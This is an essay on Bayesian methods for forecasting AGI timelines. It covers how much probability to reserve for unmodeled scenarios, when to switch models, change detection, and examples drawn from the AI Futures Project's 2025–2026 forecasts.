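If a forecaster's list of hypotheses is fixed and includes the true one, ordinary updating almost certainly brings the forecaster's predictions to the true probabilities in the long run. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, examined what happens when the list can grow. The guarantee still holds if the forecaster eventually stops adding hypotheses, but they proved that it can fail if new ones keep arriving, even when the true hypothesis is already on the list.

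Their counterexample uses a fair coin, with "the coin is fair" among the hypotheses. From time to time, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that gives the exact sequence of past tosses a probability of 1 and says the next toss is biased. The true hypothesis gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. After 20 tosses, a new hypothesis with a prior of one in 2,048 would therefore be about 1,000 times as probable as the true one with a prior of one half. The next tosses soon discredit the new hypothesis, but by then somebody has proposed another.

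Limiting the total reserve doesn't help, because each new theory can receive half of what remains, and a long enough wait between proposals will make up for its smaller prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the real danger is that new theories can keep gaining too much probability, whereas Earman feared that late theories would get too little to compete.

Sterkenburg and de Heide restore the guarantee with two rules. New hypotheses must draw their priors from a fixed reserve of probability, and each is assigned the same likelihood for the past data as the forecaster's own predictions achieved. Data from before a hypothesis was proposed therefore neither raise nor lower its probability, and its first posterior equals its prior. With these rules, the forecaster's predictions of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list. They suspect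 that the same holds for predictions further ahead, but they haven't proved it.

In the toy forecast, the 4-month candidate would start with 5.3% of the listed probability instead of 75%. If the horizon doubled three more times the following year, the candidate's share would rise to about 60%, and another such year would raise it to 98%. Ignoring the old evidence therefore delays the forecaster by about a year, which is a long delay when some forecasts put the automation of AI research only a year or two away.

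The guarantee is of little use to an AGI forecaster, who has only a few yearly measurements and wants to predict much more than the next one. The counterexample is more useful, because a hypothesis written to fit the past can dominate after a few measurements as easily as after many. The forecaster can reduce this danger without discarding the surprising data by spreading the new hypothesis's prior over all the rates they might have chosen. This works only if they can honestly reconstruct those alternatives.

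### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists should expect their lists of possible theories to be incomplete. He studied episodes, including nineteenth-century work on heredity, in which scientists became confident in a theory by ruling out the rivals they knew of. Later scientists took seriously theories that the earlier ones had never considered. He concluded that today's fundamental theories probably also have unconceived rivals that fit the present evidence just as well.

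Ruhmkorff puts this argument into Bayesian terms in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If there is probably at least one unconceived theory as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all should be at least about as probable as that best theory. Eliminating the other stated theories leaves only these two, and the best theory's share is then

$$\frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_b)+P(H_c)} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

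where *H*b is the best theory and *H*c is the catch-all. Discovering one of the missing theories doesn't remove this limit, because there may be more. It might even be a reason to raise the probability of the catch-all, since it is another case of people having overlooked something.

The limit holds only if evidence can't count against the catch-all. The argument for Stanford's view is that nobody can test a theory that nobody has stated. But a forecaster willing to assume even a vague prediction for the catch-all can raise a candidate's probability above one half. Suppose the 7-month candidate and the catch-all each have a probability of 50%, and the catch-all makes every result from 0 to 6 doublings equally probable. If the horizon then grows exactly as the 7-month candidate predicted, that candidate's probability rises to 83%. A defender of Stanford would answer that some unstated theory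 might have predicted the same result, which is hard to refute because the catch-all itself doesn't give the result a definite probability.

Ruhmkorff replies that Stanford's history shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any exist in a particular field today. Evidence that a list is complete could also build up over time. If a theory remained stable for generations while well-funded researchers tried hard to find rivals, their failure would suggest that there were none. Ruhmkorff compares today's scientists to masons who began a cathedral knowing they wouldn't live to see it finished.

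He also argues that nobody can tell where Stanford's conclusion applies. Stanford doesn't extend it to all of science, but if people are poor judges of whether they have considered every alternative, they are also poor judges of which fields have the problem. Romanovskiy accepts that the history of science may justify a high prior on the catch-all for theories about the fundamental nature of matter, but he sees no comparable basis for one on a question such as where syphilis came from.

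Ruhmkorff tentatively concludes that scientists may reasonably choose either a high or a low probability for the catch-all, partly because some researchers may work harder on a theory they believe. This practical reason has little force for forecasters, whose task is to give accurate probabilities. Forecasters also can't yet use the reply about long-term stability, since the AI Futures Project alone revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

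## How much probability to keep for unmodeled scenarios

A forecaster who gives the catch-all some prior probability has to choose how much, and Bayes' rule shows what the choice would mean after a surprise. Let *r* be the reserve, *L*c the probability density that the catch-all gave to the observation, and *L*m the average density under the listed candidates. The catch-all's posterior is

$$\frac{r\,L_c}{r\,L_c + (1-r)\,L_m}$$

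This is more than one half whenever

$$r > \frac{L_m}{L_m + L_c}$$

In the toy forecast, the two candidates' average density at three doublings was 0.0148. If the catch-all spreads its probability evenly over 0 to 6 doublings, its density is 1/6, or 0.167, so a reserve of just over 8% is enough to make it the leading hypothesis. If it spreads its probability evenly over 0 to 60 doublings, its density is ten times lower, and the reserve has to be 47% for the same result.

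| Reserve before the surprise | Posterior, spread over 0 to 6 doublings | Posterior, spread over 0 to 60 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 56% | 11% |
| 50% | 92% | 53% |

Making the catch-all's prediction ten times vaguer therefore weakens it about as much as making the reserve ten times smaller. Most of the wider spread is wasted on implausible outcomes, even though it may look more open-minded. For example, sixty doublings in a year would take a one-hour time horizon past 100 trillion years.

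The size of the reserve matters less for larger surprises. With a 10% reserve, the catch-all becomes the most probable hypothesis after a surprise of just under 3 doublings. With a 1% reserve, this takes about 3.4 doublings, and with 0.1%, about 3.7. If the measurement error follows the heavier-tailed *t* distribution instead of a normal one, a surprise of three doublings raises a 10% reserve only to 29%.

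The reserve shrinks in ordinary years. If the horizon grows by 1.5 doublings in a year, a 10% reserve spread over 0 to 6 doublings falls to 3%, and a second such year takes it below 1%. A surprise in the third year then raises it to only 6%. That is reasonable if the reserve stands for a mistake about how AI has been progressing all along, but not if it stands for a change that hasn't happened yet, such as AI taking over much of AI research, because two years without one are weak evidence about the third. A forecaster who worries about such changes should top up the reserve each year.

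### Cromwell's rule

In an exchange in *G.A. Barnard*, Lindley told Barnard that he didn't care how large his ε was as long as it wasn't 1. He also opposed setting it to zero. He named this principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Under the rule, only logical truths and falsehoods get probabilities of 1 or 0. Lindley's example was that the theory that the moon is made of green cheese should get some probability, even if only one in a million, because a probability of zero would stay at zero even if astronauts returned with samples of cheese.

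The rule sets a minimum for the reserve but gives almost no help in choosing its size. Reserving one in a million for the catch-all satisfies the rule, but that probability would rise to only about 11 in a million after the toy forecaster's surprising year. The horizon would have to double three times a year for eight straight years before the catch-all became the most probable hypothesis, and by then the forecast would be useless.

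Savage's condition is more demanding, since he thought a catch-all was workable as long as the forecaster could believe "in good faith" that it was rather improbable. For a timeline model, that belief needs to rest partly on how often such models turn out to be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how doubt about an argument should change its conclusion. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A safety report that puts the risk at one in a billion has really given the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

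$$p = (1-r)\,p_{\text{sound}} + r\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

where *r* is the chance that the argument is flawed, and *p*sound and *p*flawed are the probabilities of the event if the argument is sound and if it is flawed. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is flawed. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

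*r* is the reserve and *p*flawed is the probability of AGI by a given date if the timeline model is wrong. The next table uses assumed values of *r* = 10% and *p*flawed = 30%.

| The model's probability of AGI by the date | After allowing for the reserve |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 99% | 92.1% |

The reserve nearly quadruples the lowest figure and makes the chance of *no* AGI in the last row about eight times as large. Ord and colleagues also note that doubt raises very low estimates, lowers very high ones and hardly changes moderate ones. A timeline model needs reserves large enough that moderate figures can move too, but never by more than the reserve itself, so a 10% reserve can't turn a 50% forecast into 30%.

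They count an argument as sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. An adequate model predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires, even if it is false in other ways. This is the right standard for deciding how much probability to reserve for unmodeled scenarios, because practically every timeline model is false in some respect. If forecasters reserved probability for the chance that a model is false in any way, the reserve would have to be close to 100%.

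### Past failures as a guide to size

Ord and his co-authors gathered failure rates from several sources. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%.

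Researchers have judged from errors in hospital drug doses that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. At that rate, a timeline model with 50 separate steps has about a 5% chance of containing at least one mistake. Many such mistakes would barely change the dates, but arithmetic is also the easiest part to get right, so other parts of the model are more likely to be wrong.

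Their historical cases involve larger failures. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. They understood the relevant physics and had strong reasons to be careful, and a good reviewer might have caught the mistake. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates additional heat, so he could have allowed for it only by keeping some probability for scenarios outside his model.

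The probability kept in reserve has to cover inputs that the forecaster was too sure of, as well as scenarios that nobody thought of. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Cotra's 2020 model, which gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the date that was the median forecast in early 2026. Both that model and Davidson's 2023 version of it assumed that effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) would grow 3.6 times a year. It actually grew 10.7 times a year, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030. The model's structure held up quite well, but its forecast still missed by about two decades. Marius Hobbhahn had criticized the model for treating key quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values.

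The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes failures in the group's April 2025 model, including a bug in how it calculated the speed-up from AI and an unnoticed assumption that software progress never gets harder. Fixing these and other problems moved the median date for full coding automation back by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence about AI had moved it.

The group's replacement model then gave a very low probability to the speed-up the group inferred in November 2026. If that counts as a failure, all three models have failed, and Laplace's rule of succession would put the next model's chance of failure at 80%. That is surely too high, because two of the three models came from the same group, people discuss them partly because they went wrong, and new inputs can partly correct a model. But 1% would also be hard to defend, since arithmetic errors alone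 could justify reserving that much. With only three cases to go on, keeping 10% to 30% for unmodeled scenarios seems reasonable.

### Which dates the reserve should favor

The reserve needs its own distribution over dates, because "the model is wrong" doesn't imply any particular date. The result of an even spread depends on which quantity the forecaster spreads the reserve over. In the toy forecast, an even spread over 0 to 6 doublings a year gives a 71% chance that growth is faster than the 7-month candidate and a 17% chance that it is slower than the 12-month one. The forecaster could equally spread the reserve over doubling times from 2 to 24 months, which covers almost the same range of growth. The chance of faster growth is then 23%, and the chance of slower growth is 55%. After the surprising year, a 10% reserve rises to about 33% under the second spread, compared with 56% under the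 first.

The choice has a large effect on the final forecast. Suppose a model gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2035, and the forecaster reserves 20% for unmodeled scenarios.

| If the model is wrong, the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 and 2035 is | Combined forecast for 2027 | For 2030 | For 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 5%, 20% (late) | 8% | 41% | 76% |
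| 60%, 80%, 95% (early) | 20% | 56% | 91% |
| 30%, 50%, 70% (both tails) | 14% | 50% | 86% |

Someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive has no grounds for ruling out next year, yet people often assume that doubt about a timeline model favors later dates. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that worries about human extinction therefore deserve little weight. Alexander wrote that people had used the same reasoning about AI timelines for years.

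Alexander also warned against estimating probabilities by counting scenarios. If an alien starship approached the Earth, a person could list a hundred things its crew might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, but that wouldn't make the danger 1%. Similarly, if a forecaster can name ten possible obstacles to AGI and two possible shortcuts, those numbers mostly reflect what the forecaster can imagine, not how likely a delay is.

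He himself suggests assigning 50% under total uncertainty, which works for a single yes-or-no statement but not for dates. A forecaster who gave 50% to AGI by 2030 and also to AGI by 2050 would be certain that it won't arrive in between.

Better arguments about direction depend on what a model omits. It may leave out a step that AGI requires, which can only add time. Halstead makes a similar point about the period after coding is automated, since real research has more stages than an idealized model. But a model may also omit a route to AGI that would save time. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this argument against Cotra's model, expecting AGI before the 2050s because either the existing approach would succeed sooner or researchers would find a new one in the meantime. Progress hasn't needed a new approach so far, but Astral Codex Ten judges his reasoning basically right because the existing approach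 has advanced so quickly.

Past errors don't settle the direction either, because different forecasters have erred in different directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project was also too optimistic in AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

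Superforecasters should therefore probably put more of their reserved probability on early dates. Widening both tails seems more sensible for a group whose scenario predicted progress that was too fast and whose next model predicted progress that was too slow. Kokotajlo did this in December 2025, before it was apparent that the model was too slow. He kept his median where the model put it, but raised his probabilities of both a dramatic acceleration within a year and a delay lasting decades. He gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

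### The adjustments of August 2026

The three forecasters at the AI Futures Project handled unknowns differently in their August 2026 update. They again used the Automated Coder as their milestone. Each ran the model with his own inputs and then adjusted the result by judgment.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
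| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues differ by only five months on the earliest of these dates but by four decades on the latest, so comparing only their medians would miss most of the disagreement.

Lifland lengthened his forecast to account for "unknown model limitations and mistakes" and, to a lesser extent, possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment before. The group's April 2025 model gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone, but he moved his own median to 2030, and he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He adjusted less this time because the new model was better tested and less likely to contain simple bugs. That is a good reason to reserve less probability for unmodeled scenarios, but his track record consists of one earlier adjustment,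 which he was judging before the milestone had arrived.

Lifland gave the same reasons in the December update, when he moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A reserve weighted toward late dates moves any forecast's 90th percentile much further than its median, because a model's estimates are easiest to doubt in the last tenth of the probability.

Halstead thought unknown unknowns should make the median later. He also listed some known factors outside the model, which pointed in both directions. Overall, he found the model too confident, and cut its 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% and its figure of nearly 90% for January 2035 to 80%. He didn't state a reserve, but Ord and his co-authors' formula shows which reserves would produce these cuts:

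| Reserve | Chance by January 2030 if the model is wrong | Chance by January 2035 if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

The reserve for unmodeled scenarios must be at least about 14% to account for the published figures, even if it gives no chance of an Automated Coder before 2030. Above that minimum, the figures are equally consistent with a small reserve that strongly favors later dates and a large one that favors them only slightly. The reserve's size would matter after a surprise, because a 50% reserve would become more probable than the model much sooner than a 14% one.

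Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model. With his inputs, its three anchors (time horizons, the speed-up of programmers and revenue) all gave similar dates. Such agreement can justify shrinking a reserve. Ord and his co-authors note that a second argument, if independent of the first, reduces the chance that both are flawed. If each of three independent methods had a 20% chance of failure, all three would fail together less than 1% of the time.

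But the three methods fed into the same larger model, and Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them. If the shared parts have a 15% chance of being inadequate, the reserve should be at least 15%, however well the methods agree. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs. Kokotajlo also wrote that he knew of no other considerations strong enough to move him far from the model. The reserve is meant to cover possibilities he didn't know of, so his statement only justifies leaving the listed ones as they are.

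All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude a government ban or an agreement to slow down. A forecast of the actual date has to include these possibilities. If there were a 20% chance that a deliberate slowdown would delay the Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60% would fall to 48%.

Lifland and Halstead's adjustments favored slower progress, but in November 2026 AI was unexpectedly found to be speeding up research faster than the model allowed. One surprise doesn't show that they were unreasonable in August, but it does show that putting nearly all the probability reserved for unmodeled scenarios on one side leaves little for surprises in the other direction.

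### The case against a large reserve

A large enough reserve would protect a forecaster from ever being badly surprised, but it would make the forecast very vague. Suppose a model gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by some date. If the forecaster keeps a 10% reserve and assigns no dates to it, the overall probability lies between 63% and 73%. With a 50% reserve, it lies between 35% and 85%, which is too wide a range to be much help to someone deciding how urgently to prepare.

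Assigning dates to the reserve removes the range but not the drawback of keeping a reserve. Suppose the toy forecast runs for ten years, with 1.5 doublings in ordinary years and 3 in surprising ones. The forecaster starts every year with equal weights on the two candidates and the same reserve, spread over 0 to 6 doublings. The table shows how much probability the forecaster gave to the whole decade of measurements, compared with a forecaster who kept no reserve.

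| Reserve | One surprise in ten years | Two surprises in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 times as much | 1.15 times as much |
| 10% | 1.03 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
| 50% | 0.11 times as much | 1.03 times as much |

A 10% reserve roughly breaks even if surprises come once a decade and improves forecasts overall if they come twice. A 50% reserve makes forecasts much worse in the first case and only breaks even in the second, because in each ordinary year it takes probability away from candidates that predicted well. The best size depends on how often the model fails, which is hard to estimate from the thin record of past failures. The table also weights all years equally, whereas a forecaster preparing for AGI may care much more about being right in the surprising ones.

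Forecasters can avoid reducing everything to one number by using a set of weighted priors, as Halpern recommended to Davidson. They would publish the model's distribution with a weight of, say, 80%, and the late and early alternatives with weights of 10% each. In the earlier example, the chance of AGI by 2030 was 50% under the model, 5% under the late alternative and 80% under the early one. The weighted average is 48.5%, almost the same as the model's figure, so a forecaster who reported only the average would hide nearly all of the doubt. With all three figures, someone choosing a policy could check whether it would also work if the chance were 5% or 80%.

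Keeping the parts separate also makes it easier to learn from a surprise. Suppose the toy forecaster splits a 10% reserve equally between a slowdown, with growth of 0 to 1 doublings a year, and a speed-up, with growth of 2 to 6. After three measured doublings, the speed-up has a posterior probability of 48% and the slowdown has less than 0.01%. A forecaster who had moved the predicted dates later to allow for unknowns would now have to move them earlier to allow for the speed-up. A forecaster who had made a single adjustment by feel could easily leave the old delay in place after the evidence had ruled out most of the reasons for it.

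## Whether to repair, down-weight or replace a model

A forecaster who keeps some probability in reserve still has to decide when to stop relying on the model. The economist Pietro Ortoleva gives an explicit rule for this in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012).

### Ortoleva's threshold

In Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model, a person has several priors in mind and a hyperprior that ranks them, but uses only one prior at a time:

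1. Start with the prior that has the most weight under the hyperprior.
2. When news arrives, find the probability that this prior gave it.
3. If that probability is above a threshold ε, keep the prior and update it with Bayes' rule.
4. Otherwise, update the hyperprior on the news, choose the prior that now has the most weight, and update that prior on the same news.

If the threshold ε is zero, the person follows Bayes' rule except after an event they thought impossible, where the rule is undefined. A higher threshold also allows a switch after events that were merely improbable. Ortoleva wanted to describe how people behave when they seem to overreact to unexpected news, so a forecaster needs a separate reason to adopt Ortoleva's rule.

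Suppose the toy forecaster's hyperprior gives 90% to the original prior, which is split between doubling times of 12 and 7 months, and 10% to a prior under which the horizon doubles every 4 months. The forecaster compares the 0.255% tail probability of three or more doublings with the threshold.

| Threshold | Response to three doublings | Time left until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Switch to the 4-month prior, which now has 86% of the weight | About 18 months |
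| 0.1% | Keep the original prior and put 99% on the 7-month candidate | About 31 months |

Box's stricter figure of 0.51% also lies between the two thresholds, so using it wouldn't change either decision.

Falling below the threshold doesn't guarantee a switch. If the 4-month prior had started with 1% of the weight, it would have risen to only 35%, and the forecaster would have gone back to the original prior. It would have had to start with a little under 2% to end up with more weight than the original.

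An ordinary Bayesian would use both priors, weighted 86% and 14%, and expect to wait about 19 months. This approach down-weights the old model without discarding it and needs no threshold. In the 2010 working paper of the same title, Ortoleva says people might use a single prior anyway because estimating many models takes a lot of work, people like simplicity, and complicated theories can overfit the data.

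The first reason is serious for timeline models, which can take months to build. But a forecaster who already has two models should average them, because choosing only the better one hides the remaining doubt. In the experiments reported in *Weighting Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), participants most commonly updated by giving full weight to the model that best fitted the data. Those who gave weight to several models often did so with bias, and weighting errors frequently made people more certain regardless of the data.

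### The charge of inconsistency

Switching priors breaks Bayes' rule. The usual objection is that this exposes the forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the forecaster accepts but that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose the toy forecaster uses the 1% threshold. Before the surprising year, an opponent offers to buy a ticket that pays $100 if the horizon grows by three or more doublings in the second year, on condition that the first year also brings three or more. The original prior gives a second such year a 0.5% chance, so the forecaster sells the ticket for 50 cents. After the surprise, the forecaster switches to the 4-month prior, which gives the ticket a 50% chance of paying, and buys it back for $50. The forecaster has lost $49.50 whatever happens in the second year.

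The opponent can add a side bet on whether the first surprise occurs, so that the forecaster loses money either way. But the forecaster gave that surprise a probability of only 0.255%, so the guaranteed loss is about 13 cents.

*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) proves a general limit on the loss an opponent can guarantee against a forecaster who might switch models. That loss can't exceed the initial probability of ever switching multiplied by the most the forecaster could lose on bets made after a switch. With a 5% chance of switching and a $100 limit on later losses, the opponent can guarantee a loss of at most $5.

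Weinstein thinks this drawback is acceptable because nobody can list every model in advance. Someone who is sure a coin is fair must still give heads a 50% chance on the next flip after 100 heads in a row. Allowing for an unknown bias fixes this, but if the coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, the person becomes increasingly convinced that it is fair and random. Adding a model of alternation still leaves out countless other patterns. He compares requiring a complete list to requiring a chess player to choose a complete strategy before the first move.

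A forecaster can change views suddenly while still following Bayes' rule. Grim, Seidl and McNamara modeled scientific theories as networks of linked probabilities, fed them random evidence, and found that long periods of little change alternated with abrupt shifts. A forecaster needs to depart from the rule only when the right model was not among those originally considered.

Weinstein also criticizes Ortoleva's threshold for applying to each piece of news separately. A forecaster who runs enough checks will therefore eventually switch models, even if the current one is sound.

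Under his remedy, a forecaster who begins to suspect a pattern names, before seeing them, the future results that would justify rejecting the model. The probability that the model assigns to those results at that moment counts against a fixed total, such as 5%. If the forecaster stays within the total however events unfold, the chance of rejecting a sound model is no more than that total. The forecaster doesn't have to know what the replacement will be. In the toy forecast, naming "three or more doublings" would have used up about a quarter of a percentage point.

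### False alarms and delay

Engineers who monitor power networks or factories also have to decide when a run of odd readings means that something has changed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review the methods they use. A stricter standard of evidence produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The toy forecast's yearly check involves the same trade-off:

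| Threshold | Growth needed to reject the model | Chance of a false alarm in ten years | Chance of rejection in the first year if the true rate is three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.74 doublings | 9.6% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 3.15 doublings | 1.0% | 38% |

A check on one year at a time ignores what happened before. The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum") keeps a running total instead:

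$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here *x*n is the latest measurement, *f*0 is its probability density if nothing has changed, and *f*1 is its density after the change. The total starts at zero, tends to stay low if nothing has changed, and climbs after a change. Let *f*0 be the 7-month candidate and *f*1 the 4-month one. If the horizon grew by 2.6 doublings every year, no single year would fail the 1% check, but the total would rise by about 1.25 a year and pass the alarm level of 4.6 in the fourth year. That level is the natural logarithm of 100 and corresponds roughly to one false alarm per century.

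Xie and her co-authors also give a formula for the best achievable delay when false alarms are rare. It is approximately |ln α|/*D*, where α is the yearly rate of false alarms and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new process from the old. If the horizon had been doubling every 7 months, the formula gives these delays:

| New doubling time | Delay with one false alarm per century | With one per thousand years |
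|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 months | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |
| 6 months | 28 years | 42 years |

Small changes in the doubling time are almost undetectable with measurements this noisy, but they also matter less. Shortening it from 7 months to 6 would bring the 167-hour horizon forward by only about four months.

The formula assumes independent measurements and a known new process, and a forecaster has neither. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed methods that limit how often false alarms occur and need much weaker assumptions. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) distinguishes this from limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which often takes longer to detect a real change. Weinstein's budget limits that probability, so it suits someone for whom even one mistaken switch would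 be very harmful.

With more data, detection can be much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability and tests whether it can reveal a doubling in the speed of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if it affected every new AI model. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. An alarm should therefore raise a 10% probability of acceleration to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Applied to actual scores, the method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 that counted as a detection, so a forecaster who relied only on that threshold would have recorded no change.

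Forecasters who find a break by searching for it should also account for uncertainty about its date. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power in research experiments, compared with human experts. The doubling time of this measure fell from 14 months to 3 in December 2025. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, but treating the date of the break as known would have narrowed it to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

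### What each error costs

An AGI forecaster who acts on a false alarm replaces a sound model with an untested one. People who believe the new, earlier dates may abandon research that needs five years to produce results, and they may ignore the next warning. A forecaster who misses a real change leaves people preparing for a date that is too late. In the toy forecast, keeping the 7-month rate when the true one is 4 months puts the 167-hour horizon 13 months too late. Unnecessary haste does harm, but people can slow down again, whereas they can't recover preparation time after AGI has arrived.

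If missing the change would be five times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting on the faster model whenever its probability exceeds one in six. A 4-month model that started at 1% has a probability of 35% after the surprise, so people should prepare for faster growth even though the old model is still more likely to be right. If the two errors were equally bad, they would keep to the old plan. After a year of unexpectedly *slow* growth, switching too readily would be the more dangerous mistake.

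These consequences should affect what people do with a forecast, not the probabilities in it. A forecaster who moves the dates earlier as a precaution hides the 35% from readers, who need it to weigh the consequences they face.

### Finding the faulty part

When a prediction fails, it is difficult to trace the failure to one faulty assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A timeline model has a core, such as steady exponential growth, and auxiliary assumptions that connect the core to measurements and dates. One auxiliary assumption is that time horizons are a good measure of the distance to AGI.

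| Possible fault | How to check | What to do if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Measure again with different tasks or methods | Correct the data and keep the model |
| Wrong input | Estimate the input from evidence other than the surprise | Change the number |
| Wrong auxiliary assumption | Test that assumption separately | Replace it, and give the model's dates less weight until then |
| Wrong structure | See whether any plausible inputs would fit, and whether errors keep growing in one direction | Replace the structure |

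The AI Digest survey for 2025 illustrates two of these faults. The outdated revenue figure was a wrong input. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecast was too low partly because of an auxiliary assumption many respondents made, that companies would avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. Correcting that assumption would change the forecast of reported scores without changing anyone's view of how fast AI was improving.

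Agreement between two measures doesn't rule out bad data. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index both showed progress accelerating in 2024, but that this may be only because they share a flaw. Developers build AI systems with benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise faster than general ability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train AI intensively. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This suggests a real but uneven change, but the evidence from WeirdML is weak because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning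 models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

### When protecting the core is reasonable

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains how Bayes' rule divides the blame. Let *h* be the core theory, *a* an auxiliary assumption and *d* an observation that is impossible if both are true. If every other combination made the observation certain, then

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1-P(a \mid h)}{1-P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\,P(h)$$

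If the core of a model was much more probable than the auxiliary assumption, contrary evidence lowers the core's probability only slightly, so keeping it can be rational. Gershman uses this account to explain why human beliefs survive contrary evidence, and leaves aside whether it is the right standard for science.

In the toy forecast, the core hypothesis is the 7-month rate, with a prior of 90%, and the other 10% is on the 4-month rate. The auxiliary assumption is that the standard measurement error is 0.5 doublings. If that is false, the error is 1 doubling. The table compares Gershman's formula with a full calculation that uses the actual likelihood of three doublings under each combination of rate and error.

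| Prior trust in the assumed error | Core after the surprise, by the formula | By the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 55% |
| 95% | 31% | 30% |

In the first row, the formula leaves too much confidence in the model's core because it assumes that a wrong auxiliary assumption would fully explain the surprise. Even with the larger error, three or more doublings had only a 10% chance at the 7-month rate. Before blaming an auxiliary assumption, a forecaster should check that changing it would have made the surprise likely.

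Astronomy offers one successful and one failed attempt to repair a model. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the anomaly. Both proposals fitted the anomalies that prompted them, and only further observation showed which planet existed.

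Newton's theory had a long record of success when Le Verrier defended it. A timeline model has at most a few years of correct predictions about benchmarks and none about AGI, so forecasters have much less reason to protect its core assumptions when its predictions fail.

### Testing the replacement

A replacement model will usually fit the surprise that prompted it, so a forecaster should test it on other data. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared eight growth curves, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance.

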